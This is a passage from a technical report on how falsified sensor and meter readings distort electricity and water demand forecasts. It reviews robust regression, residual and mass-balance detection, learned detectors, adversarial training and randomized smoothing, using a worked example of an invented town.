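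The method works less well when there are many false values, because they also inflate the estimate of the typical error. Jiao and colleagues therefore give less weight to a fixed percentage of loads, those furthest from the line. This worked much better when an attack altered many loads by large amounts, but the utility has to choose the percentage without knowing how many loads are false.

### Tests on altered load records

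Hong (2017) announced *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks* (Luo, Hong and Fang, 2018) in a blog post, calling it the first paper to formally address cybersecurity in load forecasting. Luo, Hong and Fang multiplied randomly chosen past loads by random factors and tested four kinds of model on forecasts a year ahead. Support vector regression, which ignores small errors and doesn't square large ones, held up best, closely followed by ordinary regression. All four models failed when the attack was large. The same researchers then proposed three robust regressions, which Hong (2018) presents in *Robust regression models for load forecasting*.

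In their 2022 study, Luo and colleagues trained models on two years of hourly loads, summed over 20 zones, and forecast the following year. The table shows the MAPE for ordinary least squares, a reweighted fit similar to Huber's, a fit that minimizes absolute errors, and their own weighted support vector model. The spread is the standard deviation of the increases, in percentage points.

| Share of loads raised | Average increase (spread) | Least squares | Reweighted | Absolute errors | Weighted support vector |
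|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 200% (50) | 10.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| 40% | 50% (50) | 17.4% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 70% | 50% (50) | 32.5% | 29.2% | 20.6% | 9.6% |
| 70% | 50% (25) | 32.4% | 31.5% | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| 100% | 15% (30) | 12.8% | 12.7% | 12.6% | 11.3% |

The least-squares results roughly follow the rule $qp$. Raising 40% of loads by an average of 50% should make forecasts 20% too high, and raising 70% of loads by the same average should make them 35% too high. The actual errors were slightly smaller, probably because the original forecasts were about 2% too low on average.

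The robust methods were about as accurate as least squares on clean data, and they lost almost no accuracy when the attack altered 5% of loads, tripling those loads on average. They also withstood an attack that altered 40% of loads, so a utility that uses regression has little reason not to use a robust version.

Luo and colleagues emphasize that their model's error stays below 10% even in the 70% case, but this result depends on the false values being widely scattered. With a spread of 50 points, some altered loads more than double while others fall, so the true loads remain the largest group of values that agree with one another. When the spread was half as large, the model's error rose to 28.3%. Random test attacks can therefore make a robust method look safer than it would be against a consistent bias.

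Song and Wang designed another regression, SARM (Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Model), for archives with a high share of false values. If a load lies at a distance $r$ from the fit and $r$ exceeds a threshold $\sqrt{\delta}$, the method moves it to a distance of only

$$\frac{\delta}{r}$$

SARM adjusts only loads that differ from the fit by more than a threshold, and the further off such a load is, the closer to the fit SARM moves it. In their simulations, Song and Wang set δ, which determines the threshold, to six times the variance of the normal errors. With a typical error of 20 megawatts, the threshold is 49 megawatts, so SARM leaves a load that is 40 megawatts off unchanged but treats one that is 300 megawatts off as if it were 8 megawatts off.

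They tested a two-stage version on hourly loads from New England, altering up to 80% of the training values by random percentages. Without an attack, its error averaged 4.10% across ten areas, almost the same as least squares. They report that it forecast much better than least squares under attack, but they show these errors only in graphs and do not give the size of the changes in their description of the test. The paper is an unfinished draft with a placeholder for a conclusion.

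Luo and colleagues provide firmer evidence from the same region and years. When they altered 70% of the loads, lowering them by 30% on average, the error for the whole region was 19.1% with least squares and 4.9% with their weighted model. The changes again varied widely, from a 20% increase to an 80% decrease.

### When robust fitting fails

In the last row of the table, the attack altered every load by a modest amount, 15% on average, and all the methods had errors of 11% to 13%. If every recorded load is 10% too high, no load stands out, and the model learns the false level, as it does when customers steadily under-report.

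Robust fitting can be less accurate than least squares if most of a season's data carry the same bias. Suppose true demand at a certain hour on ten similar July days was 100 megawatts, and someone raised eight of the ten readings to 110. Least squares estimates 108 megawatts, the average. Minimizing absolute errors gives 110, the median, because it treats the two true readings as outliers. Data from other summers could correct this, but only if the archive contains enough of them and demand has not changed much between summers.

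Luo and colleagues list slowly growing bias, false weather records and attacks on peak periods among the cases that still need testing. Jiao and colleagues tested ramps, in which the false values grow and then shrink within a limited period. *Contrastive Time Series Forecasting with Anomalies* (2025) shifted whole stretches of the electricity and traffic data used to train neural networks. Its method had much lower errors than an earlier robust method when the test data also contained shifted stretches, but this does not show how either would handle a bias that grows over years.

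### Planning years ahead

Slow bias matters most in long-term planning, because planners extend trends. Suppose the invented town's average use stays at 600 cubic meters a day, but the recorded daily average drifts upward by 6 cubic meters each year. The drift from one day to the next is less than 0.02 cubic meters, while true consumption varies by tens of cubic meters. After five years, the record is 5% too high. A planner who extends this trend for another 20 years expects 750 cubic meters a day, which is 25% too high.

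By contrast, if someone tripled a single day's reading, an operator would probably notice it at once. Even if nobody did, it would raise that year's average by only about 0.5%.

Planners use population and property data as well as consumption records. *Long-Term Projections of Domestic Water Demand*, a study for the British company Thames Water, predicted each household's use from data for 2006 to 2015, including the number of occupants and the type of property. It then combined this with the expected number of households. A 5% error in either figure makes the total 5% wrong, so false population records can distort the forecast as much as false meter records.

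What a wrong long-term forecast costs depends on the decision:

- **Reservoirs and treatment plants:** As with power stations, a wrong forecast leads to too much capacity or too little, and a shortage can last for the years it takes to build more.
- **Drought plans:** If the town has 90,000 cubic meters in a reservoir and no inflow, the water lasts 150 days. A forecast that is 10% too low suggests 167 days, so restrictions may start more than two weeks late.
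- **Tariffs:** The Water Research Foundation's *Short-Term Water Demand Forecasting* (2017) notes that forecasts for less than ten years ahead inform budgets and rates. A utility that must recover $400,000 from sales of 200,000 cubic meters needs to charge $2.00 per cubic meter. If it expects to sell 10% more, it charges $1.82 and ends the year $36,000 short.
- **Pipes and power lines:** Engineers size these for peak demand in one area. A single false reading hardly changes a yearly total, but it can set a false record for the peak.

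### How wrong long-term forecasts are without an attack

Utilities make large errors in long-term demand forecasts even without sensor manipulation. *Water Demand Projection Accuracy and Demand Management Trends in California Cities* (Capone and Marston, 2025) examined the plans of 61 California water suppliers from 2000 to 2020 and found that the suppliers overestimated demand by an average of 25% five years ahead and 74% twenty years ahead. An earlier version of the study, *Water Demand Projection Accuracy and Conservation Trends in California Cities* (2025), gave 18% and 41%, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

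The main cause was wrong assumptions about water use per person, not about population. Suppliers mostly expected use per person to stay level or rise, but it fell by 1.9% a year, or about 32% over 20 years. A supplier that predicted its population perfectly but assumed constant use per person would therefore have overestimated demand by 47%. The Pacific Institute's *An Assessment of Urban Water Demand Forecasts in California* found the same problem at the state's ten largest suppliers, where use per person fell twice as fast as expected.

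Capone told Live Science that suppliers could pass the cost of unneeded water or new infrastructure on to customers (*Californians have been using far less water than suppliers estimated*). Neither that article nor the study's abstract estimates the total cost.

A false archive that shifts a 20-year forecast by 3% matters little if the forecast is already 74% too high, though it would be almost impossible to notice from the forecast error. None of these planning studies tests deliberately falsified records. The load tests come closest, but they forecast only a year ahead and mostly use random changes, so they provide little evidence of what a slow bias would do to a 25-year plan.

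### Time to find the error

A planner has more time than a pump operator to find a false record. Water audits compare the water that enters a network with the water that customers pay for. If the town bills 540 of its 600 cubic meters a day, it loses 10%. If the recorded inflow drifts up to 630 while billing stays the same, the apparent loss grows to 14%. Staff would probably look for leaks first. If they found none, they would have a reason to test the inflow meter and compare the archive with its original readings. An intruder who also raised the billing records would create bills that customers dispute or payments that do not match the bills.

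An outside review can also question the assumptions behind a plan. RAND's *Estimating Future Water Demand for San Bernardino Valley Municipal Water District* evaluated the forecasting methods of the district's local suppliers and replaced them with a common one that covers a range of possible futures. With a range, a utility can build in stages and postpone the next stage if demand does not grow.

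California suppliers revise their plans every five years, so they have several chances to correct a 20-year forecast before it comes due. Yet they kept overestimating demand through repeated revisions in the period that Capone and Marston studied. A new forecast corrects little if it uses the same false records or assumptions, so a utility also needs to compare its old forecasts with independently checked consumption.

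## Detecting and repairing false readings

An operator has to decide whether to trust this morning's readings before the next forecast runs, and software does most of the checking. In *A Methodology and a Software Tool for Sensor Data Validation/Reconstruction*, Cugueró-Escofeta, García and colleagues describe a system for the water network around Barcelona, a region of about 4.5 million people. More than 200 flow meters and 115 tank level sensors report every ten minutes. The software runs six tests on each reading, starting with whether it arrived on time and ending with a comparison against a forecast. It replaces any reading that fails a test with an estimate.

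### Range, rate of change and equipment

The simplest tests flag physically impossible values. *Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations* (Zahumenský, 2004) proposes limits of −80 and +60 °C for air temperature. A one-minute value that differs from the previous one by more than 3 °C counts as suspect. So does a temperature that varies by less than 0.1 °C over an hour, because the instrument may be stuck. These rules need exceptions, since melting snow can hold the ground at 0 °C for hours.

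Other tests compare two quantities at the same site. The dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense, cannot be higher than the air temperature. If a station reports a dew point of 17 °C and an air temperature of 15 °C, at least one reading is wrong. The Catalan system compares a flow meter's readings with the position of the valve on the same pipe, since water cannot flow through a closed valve.

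In January 2014, one Catalan flow meter recorded negative flows and another recorded a sudden peak. Range limits caught both faults, and rate-of-change limits also caught the second. The changes in the attack on the Spanish water model were much smaller, equal to at most 5 cubic meters or half a degree in the invented town. Limits wide enough to allow ordinary weather and consumption will not catch changes this small.

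### Comparison with nearby sensors

Suppose the town's weather station reports 34 °C while four nearby stations report 29.6, 30.0, 30.4 and 30.8 °C. Their median is 30.2 °C, so the town's reading is 3.8 °C too high, unless a local storm has cooled the other four. This comparison takes longer than a range check. NORDKLIM, a Nordic cooperation on climate work, notes that the software has to wait until enough stations have reported, or compare the reading with a weather model instead.

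A utility with few official weather stations nearby could use private ones. The Met Office's *Crowdsourcing PWS Quality Control* (2023) tested a tool that checks readings from private stations. The tool worked for temperature and pressure but rejected too many wind readings to be useful for wind. The evidence comes from a single British case study, but it covers temperature, which is what most demand models need.

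Household water meters are harder to compare, because one family may be on vacation while the next fills a pool. Oluyomi and colleagues therefore look at the whole group. They rescale the readings $W_i$ of $N$ households and divide their harmonic mean by their ordinary average:

$$Q = \frac{N \big/ \sum_i (1/W_i)}{\sum_i W_i \big/ N}$$

If four households use 10 liters each, $Q$ is 1. If someone lowers two readings to 5 and raises the other two to 15, the total is still 40 liters, but $Q$ falls to 0.75. This attack moves costs from some customers to others and would not affect a forecast based on the total. $Q$ also changes when all the false readings are too low, an attack that does affect the forecast.

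The researchers tested the method by simulating attacks on three months of data from 92 households in Alicante, Spain. In tests where the attacks lowered the readings, false alarms came 23 days apart on average. This average is rough because three months contain only about four such intervals.

### Mass balance

Water that enters a tank either leaves it or raises the level. The Catalan system uses this to predict each level reading from the previous one, and the difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual:

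$$r_k = x_k - \left(x_{k-1} + \frac{\Delta t}{A}\,(q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})\right)$$

Here $x_k$ is the measured level, $A$ the floor area of the tank, $\Delta t$ the time between readings, and $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ the measured flows. The software raises an alarm if

$$|r_k| > \mu + 3\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the residual in normal operation. If the residuals follow a bell curve centered on zero, 99.7% of them stay within this threshold.

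The invented town's tank has a floor area of 150 square meters. At 9 a.m. the level is 2.00 meters, and over the next hour the flow meters record 50 cubic meters flowing in and 35 flowing out. The level should rise by 15/150, or 0.10 meters, to 2.10. The gauge shows 2.02, so the residual is −0.08 meters. If σ is 0.02 meters, the threshold is 0.06, and the software raises an alarm. The alarm does not identify the cause, which could be a wrong reading from the inflow meter, the outflow meter or the gauge, or a leak of 12 cubic meters.

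A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more false readings. The figures below are for one test an hour and a flow meter whose readings are off by 9 or 3 cubic meters an hour.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Chance of missing 9 m³ in one test | Chance of missing 3 m³ in one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 m (2σ) | 22 hours | 16% | 84% |
| 0.06 m (3σ) | 15 days | 50% | 98% |
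| 0.08 m (4σ) | 1.8 years | 84% | 99.9% |

Adding up the residuals reliably detects the smaller error, which no threshold in the table does. An error of 3 cubic meters shifts each residual by 0.02 meters, which adds up to 0.48 meters over 24 hours. Independent random errors partly cancel and typically add up to only 0.10 meters. A three-sigma threshold on the daily total would miss the error about 3% of the time. This method can delay detection by up to a day. Oluyomi and colleagues use the same idea, adding up deviations from the normal range over several days before they confirm an attack. A worn meter would also set off the alarm, but the utility needs to know about that anyway.

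They also advise against judging a detector by its false alarm rate, because the burden on staff depends on how often the test runs. A rate of 0.27% means one false alarm every 15 days for the town's tank. If the Catalan utility ran a test with the same rate on 115 level sensors every ten minutes, it would get about 45 false alarms a day. They measure missed attacks by the damage done before the alarm, since an attacker who knows the method may be able to avoid setting it off.

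### A second forecast

When a sensor has no neighbors and no tank to compare it with, the Catalan system forecasts each reading from the sensor's own history. It uses the Holt–Winters method, which adds a smoothed level, a trend and a daily pattern, and then applies the same residual test to the result. A utility can also compare its main demand forecast with a simple one, such as the four-week average.

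A forecast that keeps learning from a drifting sensor will follow the drift. In the simplest version of smoothing, without a trend, the gap between the reading and the forecast settles at

$$\frac{d}{\alpha}$$

where $d$ is the drift per step and $\alpha$ the weight of the newest reading. If a meter drifts by 2 cubic meters a day and α is 0.2, the gap stops growing at 10 cubic meters, even after 50 days, when the meter is wrong by 100. A method that also learns the trend leaves an even smaller gap. A second forecast is therefore good at finding sudden changes and poor at finding slow ones, for which the utility needs a mass balance or a freshly calibrated meter.

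### Heatwaves and false alarms

Suppose the town's four-week average is 640 cubic meters a day, with a typical error of 30, so the three-sigma threshold is 90. If the town uses 800 cubic meters on the first day of a heatwave, the gap of 160 triggers an alarm even though every meter reading is correct. Zahumenský warns of the same problem with weather data, where extreme conditions can make correct readings look suspect.

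The false alarm does harm if the software then replaces the correct reading of 800 cubic meters with 640. If the next day is equally hot and the town pumps for the lower figure, it will fall 160 cubic meters short, which is more than the 150 its tank holds above the reserve at midnight. A wider threshold in summer would prevent the alarm but miss more false readings. The operator would do better to look for evidence that changes in a heatwave but not when someone falsifies a demand reading.

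| Evidence | Real heatwave | Demand reading raised on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Demand compared with the four-week average | Far above | Far above |
| Temperature at several stations | High | Ordinary |
| Tank balance | Adds up | Does not add up |
| Electricity used by the pumps | High | Ordinary |

A false reading can also make an extreme day look ordinary. If someone lowered the reading of 800 cubic meters to 700, it would be only 60 above the average, and the second forecast would not trigger an alarm. But the tank balance would be off by 100 cubic meters, or two-thirds of a meter of water depth in the tank.

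### Learned detectors

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a series of readings into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the series from them. If trained only on normal readings, it rebuilds normal patterns well and unusual ones badly, so a large error suggests a problem. In *A Deep Learning Approach for False Data Injection Attacks Detection*, Giannubilo, Giorgeschi and colleagues tested three versions on water levels from the river Mincio in northern Italy. They lowered the readings in ways that would make the control system open a dam too far.

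All three versions of the detector caught every attack that used random values. Attacks that replayed old readings were harder to detect. One version caught them all but raised many false alarms, and the version that the researchers recommend caught only 17 of 50 on one sensor. Another version missed all 50 gradual attacks on one sensor. The scoring was also lenient, because an attack counted as detected if a single altered reading triggered an alarm.

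#### Comparing forecasts from shortened inputs

In December 2025, Ma and colleagues published a detector for pretrained forecasting models that relies on the models' ability to accept inputs of different lengths. It splits, for example, 480 hourly readings into two series, one with the odd-numbered readings and one with the even-numbered, and the model makes a forecast from each. With true readings, the two forecasts usually rise and fall together. An attacker's changes work in combination across the full series, so removing half of them tends to make the forecasts disagree.

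The detector measures agreement by the correlation between the forecasts, which is 1 if they move exactly together, and rejects any input whose correlation is below a threshold. Setting the threshold requires only true readings. For TimeGPT on temperatures from electricity transformers in China, the threshold was 0.915. The table gives the share of true inputs rejected and the share of attacks missed. The TimeGPT figures are for series split in half.

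| Model | Transformers: rejected / missed | Northern Illinois: rejected / missed | Romania: rejected / missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | 1.5% / 3.0% | 4.5% / 4.5% | 0% / 7.3% |
| TimeLLM | 7.2% / 8.7% | 3.5% / 0.9% | 1.0% / 2.0% |
| TimesFM | 2.9% / 1.9% | 3.9% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% |

The detector found between 91% and 100% of the attacks. It did equally well against attackers who knew TimesFM's parameters, missing at most 1% of their attacks. Most test sets held only about 100 inputs, so one or two inputs account for many of the differences in the table.

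As in the tank test, a stricter threshold catches more attacks but rejects more true inputs. With TimesFM on the transformer data, one setting rejected 1.9% of true inputs and missed 8.7% of attacks, while a stricter one rejected 5.8% and missed 2.9%. If 3.9% of true inputs were rejected, a utility would get about 14 false alarms a year with daily forecasts and almost one a day with hourly forecasts.

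According to Ma and colleagues, about 30% of the attacks that got through did no measurable harm, but others did a lot, and one tripled the forecast error. The method compares forecasts only with one another. A meter that reads 5% too high all week raises both halves of the series alike, so the utility needs an outside measurement to notice the error.

#### Detection and repair in one system

In a later study, Shi and colleagues combined a detector with a repair step and a program that searches equipment logs. Their detector has to work before the true demand is known, so it hides the latest part of the input, uses the forecasting model to predict it from the earlier part, and compares the prediction with the hidden readings. Six small networks each evaluate one kind of evidence, such as the time of day or the prediction error, and a seventh accepts or rejects the input.

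The researchers report F1 scores, which combine precision $P$, the share of alarms that are real attacks, with recall $R$, the share of attacks that the detector finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best version, built around TimeLLM, scored above 0.91 for both attack methods on all three electricity datasets. Versions built around TimesFM scored as low as 0.78, and TimeGPT's own anomaly detection never exceeded 0.32. Most of the success seems to come from the choice of inputs rather than the elaborate training, since boosted trees with the same kinds of input scored 0.946 in a separate comparison, against 0.965 for the full system.

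The test data contained as many attacked inputs as true ones, which inflates the F1 score. In the comparison with boosted trees, the full system found 96.2% of attacks and wrongly rejected 2.2% of true inputs. If an attacker altered one input in a thousand, the system would find 96 of the 100 attacks among 100,000 inputs but also raise about 2,200 false alarms. Only 4% of its alarms would be real, and its F1 score would drop to 0.08.

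To repair a rejected input, the software separates slow changes in the series from fast fluctuations and shrinks the fast ones. It sets the amount of shrinkage by looking for a similar stretch in the same customer's past data. This reduced the error in the readings by 35% to 83%, depending on the dataset and the attack. The 83% comes from an attack that made enormous changes to the Illinois data, where repair cut the relative squared error from 11.5 to 1.9. A flat line at the true average would score 1, so the repaired readings were still poor. With the other attack on the same data, repair improved TimeLLM's forecasts by 50% but TimesFM's by only 10%.

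Detection and repair took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at worst on a powerful workstation. Shi and colleagues compare this with a 16-millisecond limit from an IEEE standard for messages within substations. That limit also includes the time to send the message, which leaves only 1.5 milliseconds for sending in the worst case. Detection and repair don't need to be this fast for a demand forecast that runs every hour.

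The third part, a language model, reads the logs of grid equipment and has to cite the log lines that support each alert. In a simulated grid over 30 days, it found 14 of 18 attack windows and raised five false alerts. Fixed rules found 11 and raised eight false alerts. The model did best on malicious commands, where it found all seven attacks. It found only two of the four attacks that manipulated measurements, the type closest to this report's subject. The researchers had told it which four types of attack to look for, so the test does not show how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

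Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defense works in general, but not its exact settings, the forecasting model's parameters or the clean data used to train it. The assumption about parameters is too optimistic for TimesFM, whose parameters are public. Neither of the two attack methods was tailored to the defense.

### Independent physical measurements

Attackers can evade learned detectors, because these detectors rely on data that the attacker may have altered. Physical measurements from separate instruments are harder to falsify consistently, since each one limits what the others can plausibly show.

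Suppose the town pumps 720 cubic meters in a day and someone makes the pump flow meter show 648. The tank then holds 72 cubic meters more than the balance predicts, and its level is almost half a meter higher than expected. The pumps have also used about 140 kilowatt-hours of electricity, but pumping 648 cubic meters would take only about 126. To hide the false flow, an attacker would have to change the level and electricity readings by matching amounts at the same time, and the electricity meter may belong to a different company.

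This protection depends on keeping the measurements separate. If all three pass through one controller, a single intruder can change them together, even when every message carries a valid authentication tag. A gauge that staff can read at the tank does not have this weakness.

### What an operator does after an alarm

#### Repair or substitute the readings

Repair makes sense if the disturbance is small and the utility has good records of similar days. Shi and colleagues' software doesn't attempt a repair when it finds no similar stretch in the past data. On normal days it repaired 94% of rejected inputs, and the repair made the forecast noticeably worse in 2% of cases. During rare events it repaired only 55%, and the share of harmful repairs rose to almost 10%, so it is risky to rely on automatic repair during a heatwave.

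The Catalan system replaces a rejected reading with an estimate from the mass balance or from the sensor's history, whichever has recently been more accurate. If a gateway failure also cuts off the neighboring sensors, the system can use only the history. UPC, the technical university in Barcelona where the system originated, built a similar tool for Tarragona's water network. It checks flow meters hourly or daily, automatically replaces anomalous values and then calculates water balances.

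Automatic substitution can hide the evidence of an attack. If the software replaces a flow reading with the value that makes the balance add up, a later balance check on the repaired data will pass. The utility should therefore label every substituted value as an estimate and keep the original reading beside it.

#### Use a simpler forecast

When Shi and colleagues' software leaves a suspect input unrepaired, it uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent demand will continue. The fallback should not depend on the suspect sensor. If the temperature reading looks false, the utility can use a model without weather data, and if this week's consumption looks false, it can use an average of earlier weeks.

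The errors that Kaljevic and colleagues measured suggest what this costs: 1.99% with exact temperatures, 2.69% without any and 5.62% with very noisy ones. If a false temperature does as much damage as that noise, and $p$ is the probability that an alarm is real, the fallback is more accurate on average when

$$1.99\,(1-p) + 5.62\,p > 2.69$$

This holds if $p$, the share of alarms that are real, is above about 0.19. If only 4% of a detector's alarms are real, the operator should look for further evidence before switching.

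The operator can also prepare for either forecast to be right. If the main forecast is 720 cubic meters and the fallback is 800, pumping 800 costs the town about $3 more. If the lower forecast was right, the extra water stays in the tank, if there is room. A power company can keep an extra station ready for the same reason, but this costs much more.

#### Switch to manual control

If the operator no longer trusts the controller either, someone has to read the gauge at the tank and switch the pump by hand. On the hot day, when the town uses 800 cubic meters, the pump has to run at full speed for 13 hours and 20 minutes. With 300 cubic meters in the tank and the pump off, the water above the reserve lasts about four and a half hours at average demand, so someone has to check the gauge more often than that. One person can do this for a single tank, but not for the 170 tanks in the Catalan network.

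## Training and testing models to withstand false readings

No detector catches every false reading, so it helps if the readings that get through hardly change the forecast. A utility can train its model to resist them, or build it so that no single input matters too much. It then has to test the model on false readings, because one that is accurate on true readings may still fail badly.

### Adversarial training

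Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the forecast error small on past data. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that keep it small even when someone alters the inputs in the most harmful way:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum stands for the attacker, who picks the worst changes δ within the limit ε. The outer minimum stands for the utility, which picks the parameters. The software approximates this with a loop:

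1. Take a batch of past readings and the demand that followed.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and search for the changes within ε that raise the error most, usually by projected gradient descent.
3. Make forecasts from the altered readings and compare them with the true demand.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce that error.
5. Go on to the next batch and search for new changes, because the old ones targeted the old parameters.

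The search makes training slow. With 100 search steps per batch, each adjustment takes roughly 100 times as much computation as in ordinary training.

A linear model shows what the loop does to the weights. The worst changes add the same amount to the absolute error of every forecast:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\,|y-\hat{y}(x+\delta)| \;=\; |y-\hat{y}(x)| + \varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

For a regression that minimizes absolute errors, adversarial training is therefore the same as ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. In the example with 60 weights of 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this penalty is 15 cubic meters. Halving all the weights would lower it by 7.5 cubic meters, but the model would respond half as strongly to real heat and changes in consumption. If that adds more than 7.5 cubic meters to the ordinary error, the change isn't worth it.

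### Gains and losses in accuracy

In an early test, training a model on altered data seemed to reduce its accuracy on clean data only slightly. Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, trained an LSTM to predict one household's daily electricity use. On clean data its root mean squared error was 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1. Iterative attacks raised this to between 0.129 and 0.458, depending on ε, the maximum change allowed to each input value. After the researchers added altered examples to the training data, the error was 0.095 on altered data and 0.080 on clean data.

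The reported 72.41% reduction in error seems to compare the original model under attack with the retrained model on clean data. Testing both models on the altered data gives a reduction of about 67%. The paper also doesn't mention computing new attacks against the retrained model, so its error of 0.095 may only show that it withstands attacks built for the original model. The paper calls the changes to the data "almost imperceptible," but the limits on them were large. An ε of 0.05 to 0.25 would allow changes of 25 to 125 cubic meters in the invented town.

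Wind power forecasting shows the trade-off more clearly. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, tested two kinds of model. One, a convolutional network, predicts the output of all German wind farms from weather maps with 8,500 points each. The other, an LSTM, predicts a single farm's output from a short series of wind speeds. The attack could change each wind speed by about 0.5 meters per second. The table shows the root mean squared error as a percentage of installed capacity.

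| Model and training | No attack | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, ordinary | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |
| Germany, adversarial | 6.22% | 6.21% | 7.77% |
| Single farms, ordinary | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |
| Single farms, adversarial | 13.24% | 13.29% | 14.99% |

Adversarial training greatly improved the national model, though some individual attacks still succeeded. A change of 0.5 meters per second in wind speed should never alter output by more than 10% of capacity, according to the power curve of a common turbine. The attack moved the ordinary model's forecasts by at least 41%, so that model was responding to patterns with no physical meaning.

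Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If costs rise in proportion to the error, the adversarially trained national model is cheaper on average only if attacks affect more than about 2.5% of forecasts, or nine days a year. Large errors usually cost disproportionately more, which lowers that figure. For the single farms, attacks would have to occur more than half the time, so adversarial training makes little sense.

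Kortmann and Cramer report the same trade-off in solar forecasting, citing a study in which adversarial training made forecasts more robust but less accurate. The trade-off doesn't always occur, however. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), a study of particle accelerator equipment, found that additional training on altered examples improved accuracy under attack by 4.7% to 18.6% and accuracy on unaltered data by 0.4%. The paper suggests that the altered examples helped because there was little training data.

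In the most recent study on electricity demand, Anand and Pappas trained a state-space model to forecast one customer's hourly consumption 12 hours ahead. They limited the attack to what a detector would miss rather than to a fixed ε, which is closer to what a utility needs to know. Adversarial training brought a modest improvement, reducing the mean absolute error under attack by at most 10%.

### Randomized smoothing

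Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack may exist than the one in the training loop. Randomized smoothing does give one. The software adds random noise to the input many times, makes a forecast from each noisy copy and uses the average. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) gives the definition:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+z)\big]$$

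Here $f$ is the original model and σ is the size of the noise. For forecasts, the median of the noisy copies is often better than the average, and its guarantee takes a few steps to derive.

Suppose someone changes the readings by a combined amount $r = \sqrt{\sum\delta_i^2}$. The noisy copies now spread around the false readings instead of the true ones, but if $r$ is small compared with σ, the two groups largely overlap. Take any forecast level, and let $p$ be the share of copies below it before the change. After the change, the share must lie between

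$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The median is the level with half the copies below it. The new median must therefore lie between two percentiles of the old forecasts, $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(r/\sigma)$.

The invented town's model has 14 inputs. If each can be wrong by up to 0.01 (5 cubic meters or half a degree), then $r$ = 0.01 × √14 = 0.037. With noise of σ = 0.05, $r/\sigma$ is 0.75, which gives the 23rd and 77th percentiles. Suppose the median of the noisy forecasts is 640 cubic meters and these percentiles are 633 and 647. Then no change within the limits can move the median by more than 7 cubic meters. The rule works in both directions, so even if the readings the utility received are false, it can use them to find a range that contains the forecast from the true ones.

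The average has a much weaker guarantee. If all that is known about the model is that its forecasts lie between 400 and 900 cubic meters, the average can move by up to

$$(900-400)\,\big(2\,\Phi(r/2\sigma)-1\big)\approx 146 \text{ m}^3$$

That is nearly all of the 150 cubic meters that the town's tank holds above its reserve at midnight, so the operator learns almost nothing from it.

#### Why the guarantee may not fit sensor data

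The median's guarantee can also be too loose. Because it limits only the combined change to the readings, it covers an attack that changes a single reading by 19 cubic meters, even though the limit for each reading is 5. If the model relies almost entirely on yesterday's consumption, the guarantee can be 3.7 times as wide as the largest shift that the 5-cubic-meter limit allows.

Longer inputs loosen the guarantee. For a week of hourly readings (168 values), the same limit gives $r$ = 0.13, and the guarantee runs from the 0.5th to the 99.5th percentile, which covers nearly every forecast the noisy copies produce. More noise would narrow the percentile range but also blur the readings. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022), which applied smoothing to forecasts, lists tighter guarantees as future work.

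The bigger problem is that false sensor data often involve large changes. If someone lowers all seven consumption readings by 50 cubic meters, $r/\sigma$ is 5.3 and the guarantee is too loose to be useful. It is also too loose when a meter gets stuck on one reading during a heatwave or a clock error shifts a day's readings by several hours.

Another kind of guarantee uses the gradient. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reviews such bounds. For a limit on each reading, the rule is

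$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le\varepsilon\cdot\max\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where the maximum covers every input the attacker could produce. This fits sensor limits better, and for a linear model it is exact. For a neural network, however, sampling gradients gives only an estimate of the maximum, and safe upper bounds tend to be far too high. In tests on a classifier, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) could guarantee safety against changes six times as large by computing the bound near each input instead of once for the whole network.

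### Simpler protection

#### Fewer inputs

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the national wind model was so vulnerable because it had so many inputs. They suggest forecasting the output of individual wind farms and scaling the results up to the region, though they did not test whether this would be as accurate. A water utility could similarly forecast each district's demand from its own inflow meter.

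Errors can spread through models that combine data from many sensors. In *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) changed the forecast for one series by altering only related series. In a utility's model, false readings from one district could distort the forecast for another district whose meters are all correct.

But dropping the other sensors can reduce accuracy a lot. Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* that combining sensors reduced the mean squared error by 39% to 63% on three highway networks. In one network the reduction was 43%, but when half the sensors went silent, the error was 7% higher than without combining them. After the researchers trained the model to fill in what it would have learned from the missing sensors, the reduction was 42%,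 with no loss of accuracy on complete data. The method requires knowing which sensors have failed, so it could help a utility once a detector has flagged a meter, but not while a false reading goes undetected.

#### A limit on the response to temperature

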